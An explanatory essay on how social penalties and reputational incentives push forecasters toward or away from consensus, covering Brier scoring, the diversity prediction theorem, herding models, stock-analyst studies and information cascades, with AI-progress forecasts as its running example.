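# Social penalties for contrarian forecasts and the accuracy of AI forecasting

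## How dissent changes the accuracy of a group's forecast

A social penalty for a forecast is a harm, from ridicule to a lost job, that other people impose on someone because of what they predict. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that during the pandemic he became convinced a revolution in generative AI was imminent, and that people ridiculed him for not seeing that the language model GPT-3 was "just a stochastic parrot", a device for stringing words together. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson bet that the computer-checked proof would stand.

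One vindicated dissenter can't settle whether communities that punish dissenting predictions forecast worse, because people retell the stories that end in vindication and forget the rest. Skeptics of fast AI progress have been ridiculed too. Aaronson wrote *On being wrong about AI* because people who expected fast progress were mocking him for saying in 2009 that, for all he knew, human-level AI was thousands of years off. The question is hardest to answer for forecasts that take decades to resolve, because until then colleagues can react only to how a forecast sounds.

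A forecast is a dated claim about the future that someone can later check, in the form of a probability, a number or a year. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. The date matters because nobody can hold a person to a claim without one. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of sceptics who say they will take notice when AI does some dramatic thing and then, once it has, insist that nobody ever doubted it would.

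The consensus forecast is a community's average or median forecast at a given time, and a contrarian forecast is one far from the consensus of the forecaster's own community, in either direction. Which forecasts are contrarian can therefore change over time. Most AI researchers dismissed Legg's forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, and Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most decorated scientists, had "thought I was pretty crazy". By 2023 both expected human-level AI within five to twenty years, and the consensus had started to move toward Legg's forecast, which he had not changed.

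Social penalties for a forecast also depend on the community. Aaronson once estimated about a 2% chance that a superintelligent AI destroys humanity. He explained, half in jest, that this was the geometric mean of the figure his "rationalist" friends (a community long worried about AI) would call sane, around 50%, and the figure his other friends would call sane, around 0.1%. His estimate is contrarian in both groups, absurdly low to the first and alarmingly high to the second, and he expected both to sneer at it.

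Disagreement differs from social penalties such as ridicule because it can give a forecaster new information. Aaronson writes that if you predict the world will change radically in some particular way, "you'll face, not merely disagreement, but ridicule". Some of his colleagues argued that language models would soon stall because they would run out of new text to train on. A forecaster can look into how much text remains and how much it matters, and then revise up or down. A contrarian learns from ridicule only that others disagree, which the contrarian already knew. A rough test is whether the reply would change the mind of someone who forecast anonymously and had nothing to lose. Ridicule mostly wouldn't, but reasoned criticism might, and it should improve the forecast to the extent that its reasons are good. The distinction is blurry, since "stochastic parrot" can be a sneer or shorthand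 for an argument about what language models lack.

### Scoring one forecast and scoring a group

The usual measure of accuracy for a community's probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

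If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is p but states q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by stating exactly what he or she believes. Someone who believes 80% but says 10% should expect a score 0.49 worse than if they had said 80%. If people shade their forecasts anyway, the incentive comes from something other than the score.

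For a group there is a neat identity, which the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem: the crowd's error equals the average error minus the diversity. Write c for the group's mean forecast, x for the outcome and f for each member's forecast. Then

(c − x)² = average of (f − x)² − average of (f − c)²

The squared error of the group's mean forecast equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Each member's error is the difference between their forecast and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the outcome. Squaring that sum and averaging it over the members leaves the variance plus the group's squared error, because differences from a mean add up to zero and the cross term vanishes.

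If four forecasters say 10% and a fifth says 80%, the group's mean forecast is 24%. If the fifth conforms and also says 10%, the mean falls to 10%.

| Fifth forecaster says | Outcome | Average individual error | Spread | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happens | 0.656 | 0.078 | 0.578 |
| 10% | happens | 0.810 | 0 | 0.810 |
| 80% | does not happen | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| 10% | does not happen | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

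The dissenter improves the group's score by 0.232 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.048 if it doesn't. The group whose mean forecast is closer to the event's true chance has the better expected score. The mean is 10% without the dissenter and 24% with the dissenter, and the midpoint is 17%, so the dissenter helps on average when the true chance is above 17% and hurts when it is below.

A dissenter can improve a group's average forecast even while being its least accurate member. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and four forecasters say 10% while a fifth says 80%. The dissenter is off by 60 points and the others by only 10, but including the dissenter moves the group's mean from 10% to 24%, which is 4 points from the true chance instead of 10. A community that judged its members one at a time would want to remove the person who was improving its forecast.

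A single dissenter has less effect on the mean forecast of a larger group. If ninety-nine people forecast 10% and one forecasts 80%, the mean rises only to 10.7%. Including the dissenter improves the mean's expected accuracy if the event's true probability is above 10.35%, barely more than the consensus, but the improvement is tiny. If the event happens, the squared error falls by about 0.013. Driving one person out of a large group therefore hardly changes its mean, and penalties would have to shift many forecasts at once to do serious damage.

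The effect of dissent also depends on which average is used. The identity holds for the mean, but many surveys report the median, or middle answer. The median of the five forecasts is 10% whether the fifth forecaster says 80% or 10%, so silencing the lone dissenter doesn't change the median. But if two of the other four privately agree with the dissenter, the median is 80% if all three report their honest forecasts and 10% if all three give in to the pressure.

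### When spread helps

As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the theorem guarantees only that the group's error never exceeds the average error of its members. More disagreement can still make the group less accurate. Suppose the fifth forecaster says 80%, for no good reason, about events that happen one time in ten. The spread rises by 0.078, as before, but the average individual error rises by 0.098, so the group's error rises by 0.020.

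*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) extends that guarantee to any strictly convex measure of error, roughly one that penalizes a big miss more than two misses half its size. Going with the average answer still beats picking one member's answer at random. But a single member can do much better than the group. When the event happens, the group of five scores 0.578, better than its members' average of 0.656 but far worse than the dissenter's 0.04.

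*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) tested whether crowds with a wider spread of guesses are more accurate. People guessed how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. The crowd's estimate beat most individual estimates in all three tasks, but the spread of the guesses had no significant correlation with the crowd's error. The diversity prediction theorem still holds, because it is an algebraic identity, but the result is evidence against using spread as a stand-in for accuracy. In practice, people who add to the spread often add to the average error too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of a related result on diverse groups of problem-solvers, similarly argues that the members' ability can't be ignored.

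Dissent improves a group's forecast only when it carries information. In the example, when the fifth forecaster says 80% and the others say 10%, the event must happen more than 17% of the time for the dissent to help.

A community has to decide how to treat a dissenting forecast before it knows whether the forecast is right. It can judge by the forecaster's reasons or by their past record, and the two can conflict. Aaronson names Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as one of the few who foresaw the rise of neural networks, but says Kurzweil's other predictions had seemed too absurdly precise to come from any sound method. The AI researcher Peter Norvig, commenting under Aaronson's post, admitted that he had the same doubts about the method, but also that Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own. Norvig hadn't resolved the conflict, though over time he leaned more towards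 Kurzweil. Someone who judged by reasons alone would have dismissed a forecaster with a good record. It is just as easy to trust a forecaster too much because of a few successes, since anyone who makes enough bold predictions will get some of them right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, argues in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* that Page's theorem is not a case for modesty, the policy of deferring to the average opinion. He says that the theorem only rearranges the standard decomposition of squared error into bias and variance, and that arguing over differences is a different activity from averaging them. His objection seems right. A group's average forecast is, on average, more accurate than that of a randomly chosen member, but a person with good grounds for an unusual view is not a random choice. Modesty is also somewhat self-defeating, because if all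 members defer to the group's average, their forecasts no longer differ and averaging them gains nothing.

The difference between arguing and giving in shows up in the arithmetic. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies Page's identity before and after people influence one another, and derives that the change in the average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in the spread. Say the event is going to happen. If all five forecasters simply meet at the mean of 24%, the average member improves, from 0.656 to 0.578, and the group's error stays exactly where it was. If the dissenter gives in and says 10%, the group's error climbs to 0.81. And if the dissenter's reasons persuade the other four to move to 40%, the mean becomes 48% and the group's error falls to 0.27. Only in the last case did what the dissenter knew reach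 anyone else. (Persuasive but bad reasons would do the same damage in reverse, of course, if the event were not going to happen.)

### How a penalty could do harm

A penalty for dissent can affect a group's forecast in four ways. Forecasters may shade their forecasts, stating a number closer to the consensus than the one they privately hold. They may copy others because agreeing is safe, so their own evidence never reaches the group. They may stay silent, which leaves colleagues to guess how many people share their view. Or they may leave the field or never enter it, so the group loses all their later forecasts.

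In the group of five, a dissenter who believes 80% but reports 40% still raises the mean to 16%. If the dissenter stays silent or leaves, the mean falls to 10%, and readers of the results see four experts in perfect agreement.

Showing that social penalties make a community's forecasts less accurate takes three findings about that community: it penalizes contrarian forecasts, its members change their forecasts in response, and the changed forecasts score worse. Researchers must compare people whose work is equally good but whose predictions differ, to show that the penalty is for the content of the forecast. They also need an estimate of what people would have predicted without the pressure, such as what they predict anonymously. Finally, they need to know the outcome, so that they can score both the public forecast and the one it replaced.

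None of these proves much on its own. Aaronson faced plenty of ridicule but kept his view of GPT-3, and even took a two-year position at OpenAI, the company that built it. He was tempted to stay silent, though, and considered giving up prediction altogether. A forecast changed under pressure may even be more accurate. A community that mocks only baseless predictions loses no accuracy, and in the five-person example, pressure on the dissenter improves the group's score whenever the true chance is below 17%. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the group penalises informed dissenters less than others, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Aaronson attributes his 2009 mistake to putting the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. A community that does the same will penalise forecasts for how far they depart from the status quo, whatever the evidence for them.

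A group's poor forecasting record does not by itself show that social pressure distorted its forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with top records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst. Neither group depends on AI researchers for jobs or good reviews, so fear of the field's disapproval probably doesn't explain their errors. Experts can also sincerely share a mistaken view. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented on Aaronson's post that around 2010 researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it implied such progress "should have been impossible with any methods in the foreseeable future". If most of the field believed this, an anonymous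 poll in 2010 would have been about as wrong as a public one.

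## Shading a forecast toward the consensus to protect a reputation

A forecaster can have good reason to shade a forecast even in a community that never mocks anybody. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) showed that forecasters who want to look well informed can do better by moving their number toward the consensus, even though no number is likely to be more accurate than the one they believe. This holds even if listeners only want to know who is well informed and will check every forecast against what happens. Economists call this shift toward the consensus reputational herding.

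### Why an honest forecast can hurt its author

Say forecasters have to predict the top score that any AI system will get next year on a test with an open-ended scale. Everyone has read the same news and, on the strength of it, expects 50. One forecaster has also done research of her own, and that evidence, taken alone, points to 90. Economists call such evidence a private signal. It could be wrong, and so could the public expectation of 50, so her honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by their precision:

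honest forecast = (τ × signal + ν × public expectation) / (τ + ν)

Here τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the public expectation, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 70.

A forecaster's listeners have read the news too, so they want to learn how good her own research is. They know the formula she uses to combine the two, and if they think she is honest, they can work backwards from her forecast of 70 to a research signal of 90. When the score comes out, they will compare it with 90, because good research gives signals close to the truth. But taking everything into account, she expects a score of about 70, so if she reports honestly, she can expect her research to look 20 points off.

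She considers 70 the most likely score, so she would look better informed if her listeners thought her research had pointed to 70. Someone whose research had pointed to 70 would honestly say 60, so she says 60.

In general, the shaded forecast is the honest formula applied twice, which squares the weight on the signal. When the signal and the public expectation are equally precise, the weight drops from a half to a quarter. It shrinks by a larger proportion when the public expectation is more precise. If her signal deserved a weight of only one fifth, her honest forecast would be 58 and her shaded one 51.6, so hardly anyone would notice that she disagreed.

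She shades her forecast because her listeners reasonably infer that a signal far from the truth probably came from a poor source, not because anyone dislikes high forecasts. The incentive disappears if there is no public expectation to shade toward, since her forecast and her signal are then the same number. It also disappears if listeners commit in advance to judging the forecast by its distance from the result, as they do with a Brier score, because she then does best by saying 70. The incentive arises when they use the forecast to judge her as a forecaster.

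The argument also assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how good she is. Better-informed people rightly put more weight on their private information, so their forecasts stray further from the public expectation, and a forecaster who is sure of her ability can show it by straying. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that people who care about their reputation for accuracy will be cautious if they are unsure of their ability and will exaggerate if they know it well.

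### What a wary audience can learn

If listeners expect forecasters to shade by that much, they will read 60 as a signal of 90, and shading no longer protects her. She then has reason to say 55, and once listeners allow for that, 52.5. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that some of the information in the signals is lost in any equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody gains by behaving differently given what everyone else expects.

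Listeners can still learn the direction of a forecaster's signal. In one equilibrium, forecasters say only "higher than expected" or "lower than expected", and listeners believe them. A forecaster with a signal above 50 thinks a score above 50 is more likely than not, so she has no reason to lie about the direction. But a forecaster whose research pointed to 90 sends the same message as one whose research pointed to 55.

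The loss is easy to work out if the public expectation and the signal each have errors with a standard deviation of 20. Repeating the public expectation gives an expected squared error of 400, and an honest forecast cuts that to 200. Listeners who hear only the direction should translate "higher" as about 61 and "lower" as about 39, for an expected squared error of 273. The direction alone thus delivers 64% of the improvement, a share that stays the same whatever the two precisions are. Oddly, a credulous audience does better here than a wary one. If forecasters shade to 60 and listeners simply believe them, the error is 250. (Ottaviani and Sørensen note that The Economist reported in 1995 on a group of London dustmen who had done surprisingly well at forecasting economic variables. The dustmen presumably had no reputation as forecasters to protect.)

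### Exaggerating to stand out

Some rewards push forecasters away from the consensus. The Wall Street Journal ran a forecasting survey twice a year and usually wrote about the most accurate forecaster. That publicity is worth a lot to someone who sells forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest in which the forecaster closest to the result wins a prize, and those who tie share it.

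Suppose everyone else in the contest is honest. Their forecasts bunch around 50, because each of them gives the public expectation some weight. The forecaster with the signal of 90 thinks a score of 70 most likely, but 71 is almost as likely, and fewer rivals will be there to share the prize. Moving a little away from the crowd costs her almost nothing in the chance of winning and gains her a noticeably larger prize. When everyone reasons this way, the weight each puts on the signal is

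(√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

which with equal precision comes to 0.62. She says 75.

Listeners who know that a forecaster is in a contest can undo the exaggeration and recover her signal exactly, which they can't do with someone who reports only a direction. Exaggeration can even help a group that only averages its members' forecasts. Every honest forecast includes the public expectation, so the average gives it far too much weight. If the true score will be 90 and many forecasters have independent signals, the signals average 90 but the honest forecasts average only 70. The table keeps the standard deviations of 20.

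| Forecasters' behaviour | Forecast after a signal of 90 | Expected squared error of one forecaster | Expected squared error of a very large group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70 | 200 | 100 |
| Shade, and listeners believe them | 60 | 250 | 225 |
| Report only the direction | 61 | 273 | 188 |
| Exaggerate to win a contest | 75 | 211 | 58 |

When every forecaster shades toward the consensus, a single forecaster's error rises by a quarter and the error of the group's mean more than doubles. Averaging partly cancels individual mistakes but not shading, because shading moves everyone toward the same point. Exaggeration makes each forecaster slightly less accurate but makes the group's mean more accurate. These figures depend heavily on the signals being independent. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and look at many of the same charts, so their errors overlap, and averaging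 would improve their accuracy less than it does in the table.

Even honest forecasts are too moderate when the result is extreme, as the honest average of 70 was when the truth was 90. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that people often mistake this for herding. Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated recent AI progress is therefore weak evidence of shading, since honest forecasters would also have underestimated it if progress was unusually fast.

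### Weighing the two motives

Most forecasters care about both their reputation and the prize for being best. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) models a forecaster's payoff as a geometric average of a reputational payoff, with weight δ, and a contest payoff, with weight 1 − δ. At δ = 0, forecasters exaggerate as in the pure contest. As δ rises, they put less weight on their own signals. They forecast honestly at exactly one value of δ, where the two distortions cancel, and shade toward the consensus above it. If δ rises far enough, precise forecasts stop being credible and forecasters can convey only coarse information.

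They then estimated δ from 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US national output for 1972 to 2004, which Business Week collected from professional forecasters at the end of each preceding year. The noise in the forecasters' private signals had about 6.5 times the variance of growth itself, so an honest forecaster should have given the signal a weight of only 0.13. They actually gave it a weight of 0.27. If the public expected growth of 3% and a forecaster's own analysis pointed to 8%, an honest forecast would have been about 3.7%, and the typical one was about 4.3%.

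The estimate of δ is 0.0047, with a standard error of 0.0030. Its small size doesn't by itself show that reputation hardly mattered, because δ depends on the units of the model and isn't a percentage of anyone's motivation. With the estimated precisions, the two motives would cancel at a δ of about 0.013, so the reputational pull was roughly a third as strong as it needed to be to keep these forecasters honest. A pure contest would have produced a weight of 0.32, not far above the estimated 0.27, and the data can't rule out that reputation played no part.

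Marinovic and colleagues admit a serious weakness in their estimate, which assumes that all forecasters start from the same public expectation. If forecasters instead use different models of the economy, their forecasts will spread out for reasons unrelated to prizes, and the method will count some of that spread as exaggeration. The method would also count overconfidence as exaggeration, because a forecaster who sincerely overrates her research will give it too much weight even if she isn't trying to win.

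### Sharing the blame

An older explanation of conformity is based on how people judge a mistake that several experts make together. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. An investment is an implicit forecast that the project will pay off, so the argument also applies to forecasters.

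In their model, some managers are smart and others are dumb, and nobody, including the managers, knows which are which. Smart managers get useful evidence about an investment, and dumb ones get noise. Evidence that misleads one smart manager tends to mislead the other smart managers too, while dumb managers err at random. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks more likely to be dumb than one who makes the same mistake as others, who may just have been unlucky.

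Suppose half of all managers are smart and smart managers always see the same evidence. One manager has already invested, and a colleague who must decide next has evidence against the investment. If the colleague acts on that evidence, observers can tell that the two managers aren't both smart. They lower their estimate of the chance that the colleague is smart, on average, from a half to a third. If the colleague copies the investment, and observers expect people in that position to copy, their estimate stays at a half. So the colleague copies to protect their reputation, and nobody else learns of the contrary evidence.

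Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required smart managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), showed that it doesn't. Suppose that errors are independent, everyone initially gives the investment a 55% chance of paying off, and each manager's evidence is right 60% of the time. The early manager invests, which reveals favourable evidence, but the later manager's evidence is unfavourable. The two pieces of evidence cancel, so the later manager's estimate returns to 55%. The unfavourable evidence is therefore probably wrong, and it is safer for the later manager's reputation to invest as if the evidence had been favourable. Scharfstein and Stein missed this because their assumptions amounted, in the symmetric version of the model, to a starting chance of exactly 50%. The later manager is then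 indifferent, and a tendency for smart managers to make the same mistakes is enough to make the later one follow the early one.

Shared blame still matters for people who have some idea of their own ability. They are tempted to depart from the consensus to show how good they are, and Ottaviani and Sørensen find that those with a middling degree of self-knowledge conform only if smart people tend to make the same mistakes. AI research around 2010 may have been an example. If learning theory really did seem to rule out fast progress, as Misha Belkin recalled, well-informed researchers would have been wrong together, and nobody would have thought less of any one of them for it. A researcher who wrongly predicted fast progress would have had no such protection.

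### What happened to stock analysts

The best evidence on these theories comes from stock analysts, who publish dated forecasts of company earnings that others can soon check. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) compared analysts' forecasts with what happened to their jobs. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy.

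That control makes the study more useful than anecdotes about ridicule, because it comes close to isolating the penalty for a forecast's content. The employers also seem to have been making a mistake, if they cared about the group's forecast. By Page's identity, removing people who are as accurate as their colleagues but further from the consensus makes the group's mean worse, because the average individual error stays the same while the spread shrinks. Some of the recorded job losses may not have been penalties, though, since analysts also leave by choice, some of them to work for investors.

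Employers also preferred optimistic forecasts. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs. For analysts covering shares that their own firm was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less and optimism more. Neither reputational herding nor the contest explains this, because these analysts were doing well by pleasing an employer that had shares to sell.

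Most studies of earnings forecasts have found that analysts move away from the consensus, although they ought to shade toward it if bold young analysts lose their jobs. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test based on the fact that the result should land above honest forecasts as often as below them, whichever side of the consensus they are on. In the example with the signal of 90, the score ends up above an honest forecast of 70 half the time, above a shaded forecast of 60 about 76% of the time, and above an exaggerated forecast of 75 only 37% of the time. A researcher can therefore collect all the forecasts above the consensus and count how often the result exceeds them. The test is designed to allow for analysts who share information and for surprises that hit a whole industry at once. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts move away from the consensus.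 Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, used different methods and also found that analysts give their private information too much weight. They do this more when their forecasts are more optimistic than the consensus, which fits the taste for optimism that Hong and Kubik found.

The evidence is less one-sided for recommendations to buy or sell shares. Jegadeesh and Kim (2007), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, looked for herding in how share prices respond to recommendations. If analysts shade toward the consensus, one who breaks with it must have strong evidence, and investors should react more. *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), a summary from Jegadeesh's business school, reports that they do, in a sample of 5,714 firms between 1993 and 2005. Investors seem to know that analysts herd and allow for it, as the audience does in the theory.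 *Do financial analysts herd?*, a later study of earnings forecasts, also finds a strategic incentive to herd, based on how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of analysts covering a company.

Studies of herding disagree partly because they use different tests. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt applied several tests to monthly exchange-rate forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. When they tested whether forecasters revise toward the current consensus, 86% of cases suggested herding. But the current consensus also reflects that month's news, and when they used an earlier consensus instead, the figure fell to 44%. A version of the Bernhardt test leaned toward forecasters exaggerating their differences from the consensus. Allayioti and Garratt attributed most of the differences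 between forecasters to differing views and noise. I would trust tests based on forecast errors more than those based on revisions, because forecasters who respond independently to the same news will appear to herd if a test uses only their revisions.

 

Analysts' standing against their rivals affects how far they depart from the consensus. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied analysts competing from 1991 to 2007 for a place on an annual "all-star" list or a promotion inside their firm. Those who were behind midway were more likely than those ahead to make their forecasts bolder for the rest of the period. The effect was stronger near the end of the contest and among inexperienced analysts. Young analysts may therefore make bolder forecasts when they have fallen behind, even if they face the harshest penalty for boldness.

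*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) studies the effect of a sudden improvement in reputation by comparing analysts who won a performance award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. Winners herded less afterwards, a change that ability alone would not explain because the runners-up were similarly able. Yan's dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, an earlier version of the work, describes herding as a way "to avoid being uniquely wrong", even if that means being wrong more often. An award makes being uniquely wrong less frightening. It may also make analysts trust their own evidence more, and the comparison can't fully separate this effect from protection against blame.

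An award that secures an analyst's reputation can free her to say what she thinks, but also to say what companies like to hear. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares analysts who came third, and so just made the all-star list, with those who narrowly missed it. The winners became more optimistic in their forecasts and recommendations.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people are more honest than the theory predicts. In an experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, described in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, some participants reported on an uncertain event and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As predicted, reporters were more truthful when the event was more uncertain and when the judges expected the truth. But many told the truth even when it wasn't in their interest. The judges also gave too much credit to reports that turned out correct, much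 as if they were scoring the forecasts against the results, and this reduced the reward for shading.

### Which motive fits AI forecasters

The theories predict different distortions for AI forecasters with different audiences. An academic whose colleagues review her papers and decide on her promotion has the reputational motive, so the theory predicts that she will shade her forecasts toward what those colleagues expect. Someone who makes a living from a newsletter, podcast or book has something closer to the contest motive. Marinovic and colleagues treat public attention as the contest prize, because the most accurate forecaster gets far more of it than the runner-up. Employees of AI companies may be in a similar position to the analysts Hong and Kubik studied, whose employers had something to sell.

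The contest model doesn't quite fit AI forecasting, because it awards the prize after the result, so a forecaster who exaggerates too much loses. Writers on AI get most of their attention on the day they publish, years before anyone can check a forecast about 2040. Those who want attention therefore have reason to exaggerate much more than the 75 in the example, and in either direction, since flatly denying that AI will amount to anything also attracts readers.

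Concern for reputation could make distant AI forecasts extremely timid or extremely bold, depending on how sure forecasters are of themselves. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody ever learned the result, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would repeat the public expectation to hide any noise in her information. They also describe a model by the economists Prendergast and Stole in which observers never see the result but managers know how good their own information is, and the managers exaggerate to show off. Stock analysts and currency forecasters offer little guidance on distant forecasts, because theirs usually resolve within a year or so.

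The direction of shading also depends on the audience. Someone who wanted the respect of machine-learning professors in 2010 would shade toward slow progress, while someone who wants the respect of people who expect superintelligence within five years would shade toward fast progress. Aaronson's half-joking 2% estimate of the chance of catastrophe shows the effect of having friends in both camps.

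It is hard to infer a forecaster's motive from a single forecast. An honest forecaster with unusual evidence would have published Legg's 2011 forecast of even odds on human-level AI by 2028, but one seeking attention, or confident enough to advertise his ability, might have published it too. Bernhardt's test could in principle distinguish these motives by checking whether results tend to fall short of bold forecasts or go beyond them, but it needs many independent results. Forecasts of AI progress over the same 18 months mostly depend on one underlying trend, so when that trend runs faster than expected, nearly all of them miss, whatever the forecasters' motives.

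## Copying earlier forecasts

Forecasters can converge on a consensus even if they don't worry about their reputations, because other people's forecasts are evidence. A researcher who hears two well-informed colleagues say that AI will soon pass some milestone has good reason to raise her own estimate. But if she defers so much that her own evidence no longer affects her forecast, her listeners learn nothing new from it. Economists call it an information cascade when people rationally copy earlier choices one after another and so stop revealing what they know. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, developed the idea independently.

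### How a cascade starts

Suppose 25 researchers take turns saying in public whether AI will pass a certain milestone within five years. Yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Each researcher has one private signal that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them, and they care only about being right. Anyone who is exactly undecided follows their own signal.

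Ada speaks first and follows her signal, which in this example points to yes. Ben speaks next and can infer her signal from her answer. If his own signal also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two equally reliable signals cancel and he is back at 50%, so he goes with his own signal and says no. Either way, his answer tells everyone what his signal was.

Cleo is third. Suppose Ada and Ben both said yes, and her signal points to no. Her signal cancels one of theirs and leaves the other, so she thinks yes is 70% likely and says yes. She would have said yes with the opposite signal too, so her answer tells Dev, who speaks after her, nothing about her evidence. Dev is therefore in exactly her position. He says yes whatever his signal, and so does everyone after him. (If Ada and Ben had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled, and Cleo would have started afresh, as Ada did.)

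The chance that Ada and Ben are both right is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the process restarts with the next two people. A cascade therefore begins with a pair that agrees, and 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%, of those pairs are wrong.

Adding more people doesn't lower that figure. There is a 93% chance that a cascade has begun by the time six people have spoken. On average, only about three and a half people speak from their own evidence, and the evidence of the other twenty-odd is never shared.

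Copying still makes sense for each person who does it, since a researcher answering alone would be wrong 30% of the time and joining the cascade nearly halves her error. But the group does worse than it would if it pooled what its members know. If the 25 researchers voted privately, the majority would be wrong 1.75% of the time. Even a private vote of seven, which would be wrong 12.6% of the time, is more accurate than a cascade of any length.

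Banerjee illustrates the waste with a hundred people choosing in turn between two restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking restaurant A is 51% likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine people have private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A. Everybody else follows. If she had gone by her own signal, the third person would have known that it favoured B and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Her choice was the best one for her, but it led the ninety-eight people behind her to what was probably the worse restaurant. Banerjee notes that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

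Cascades break easily, though, because people can work out that only the first few answers carried information, even if a thousand people in a row said yes. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated what happens when researchers occasionally publish evidence no better than one person's private signal. If signals are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in the correct cascade 81% of the time with no published evidence, 86% with an average of one release along the way, and 98% with an average of ten.

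### Adding a penalty for disagreement

The models in the 1992 papers include no social penalty. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch list sanctions on deviants as a separate explanation of conformity, as do Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001) in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*. But sanctions and learning from earlier choices can act together. What follows is derived from the model and is not a published result.

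When Ada has said yes and Ben's own signal points to no, he is exactly undecided, so any penalty for contradicting Ada, however small, makes him say yes. Cleo knows Ben would have said yes with either signal, so she learns nothing from his answer. She has only Ada's signal and her own to go on, as Ben did. If hers points to no, she is also exactly undecided, and the same small penalty makes her say yes. The same reasoning applies to everyone after her, so all 25 people give Ada's answer. Ada is wrong 30% of the time, so the group is too.

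| How the 25 people answer | Chance that the group ends up wrong |
|---|---|
| Private vote, majority wins | 1.75% |
| In turn; undecided people follow their own signal | 15.5% |
| In turn; undecided people toss a coin | 24.7% |
| In turn; any penalty for disagreeing | 30% |

If everyone fears the penalty, the whole group is no more accurate than one person alone. In the original model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, an undecided person tosses a coin. The same rule describes a group in which half the researchers fear the penalty, half don't, and nobody can tell which are which, because an undecided Ben then gives way half the time. If only one in five fears it, the group's error rate is 20%. Even a few timid people make the group less accurate, because listeners can no longer be sure that agreement reflects a person's own evidence.

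This result depends on Ben being perfectly indifferent, which follows from assuming that his evidence is exactly as good as Ada's. Suppose instead that his signal is right 80% of the time. After hearing Ada's yes, he still thinks no is 63% likely, and he will say no unless the penalty is more than about a quarter of what he gains by being right. A small penalty therefore silences people whose evidence roughly balances the consensus, but only a large one silences somebody who knows much more.

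Ada speaks first, so she has nobody to contradict. But an established field usually has an orthodoxy before anyone speaks, and it may rest on very little evidence. If it rests on none, and Ada's signal contradicts it, she is 70% sure that it is wrong, and only a penalty worth more than 40% of the reward for being right will stop her from saying so. Above that level, nobody reveals their evidence, and the group does no better than chance.

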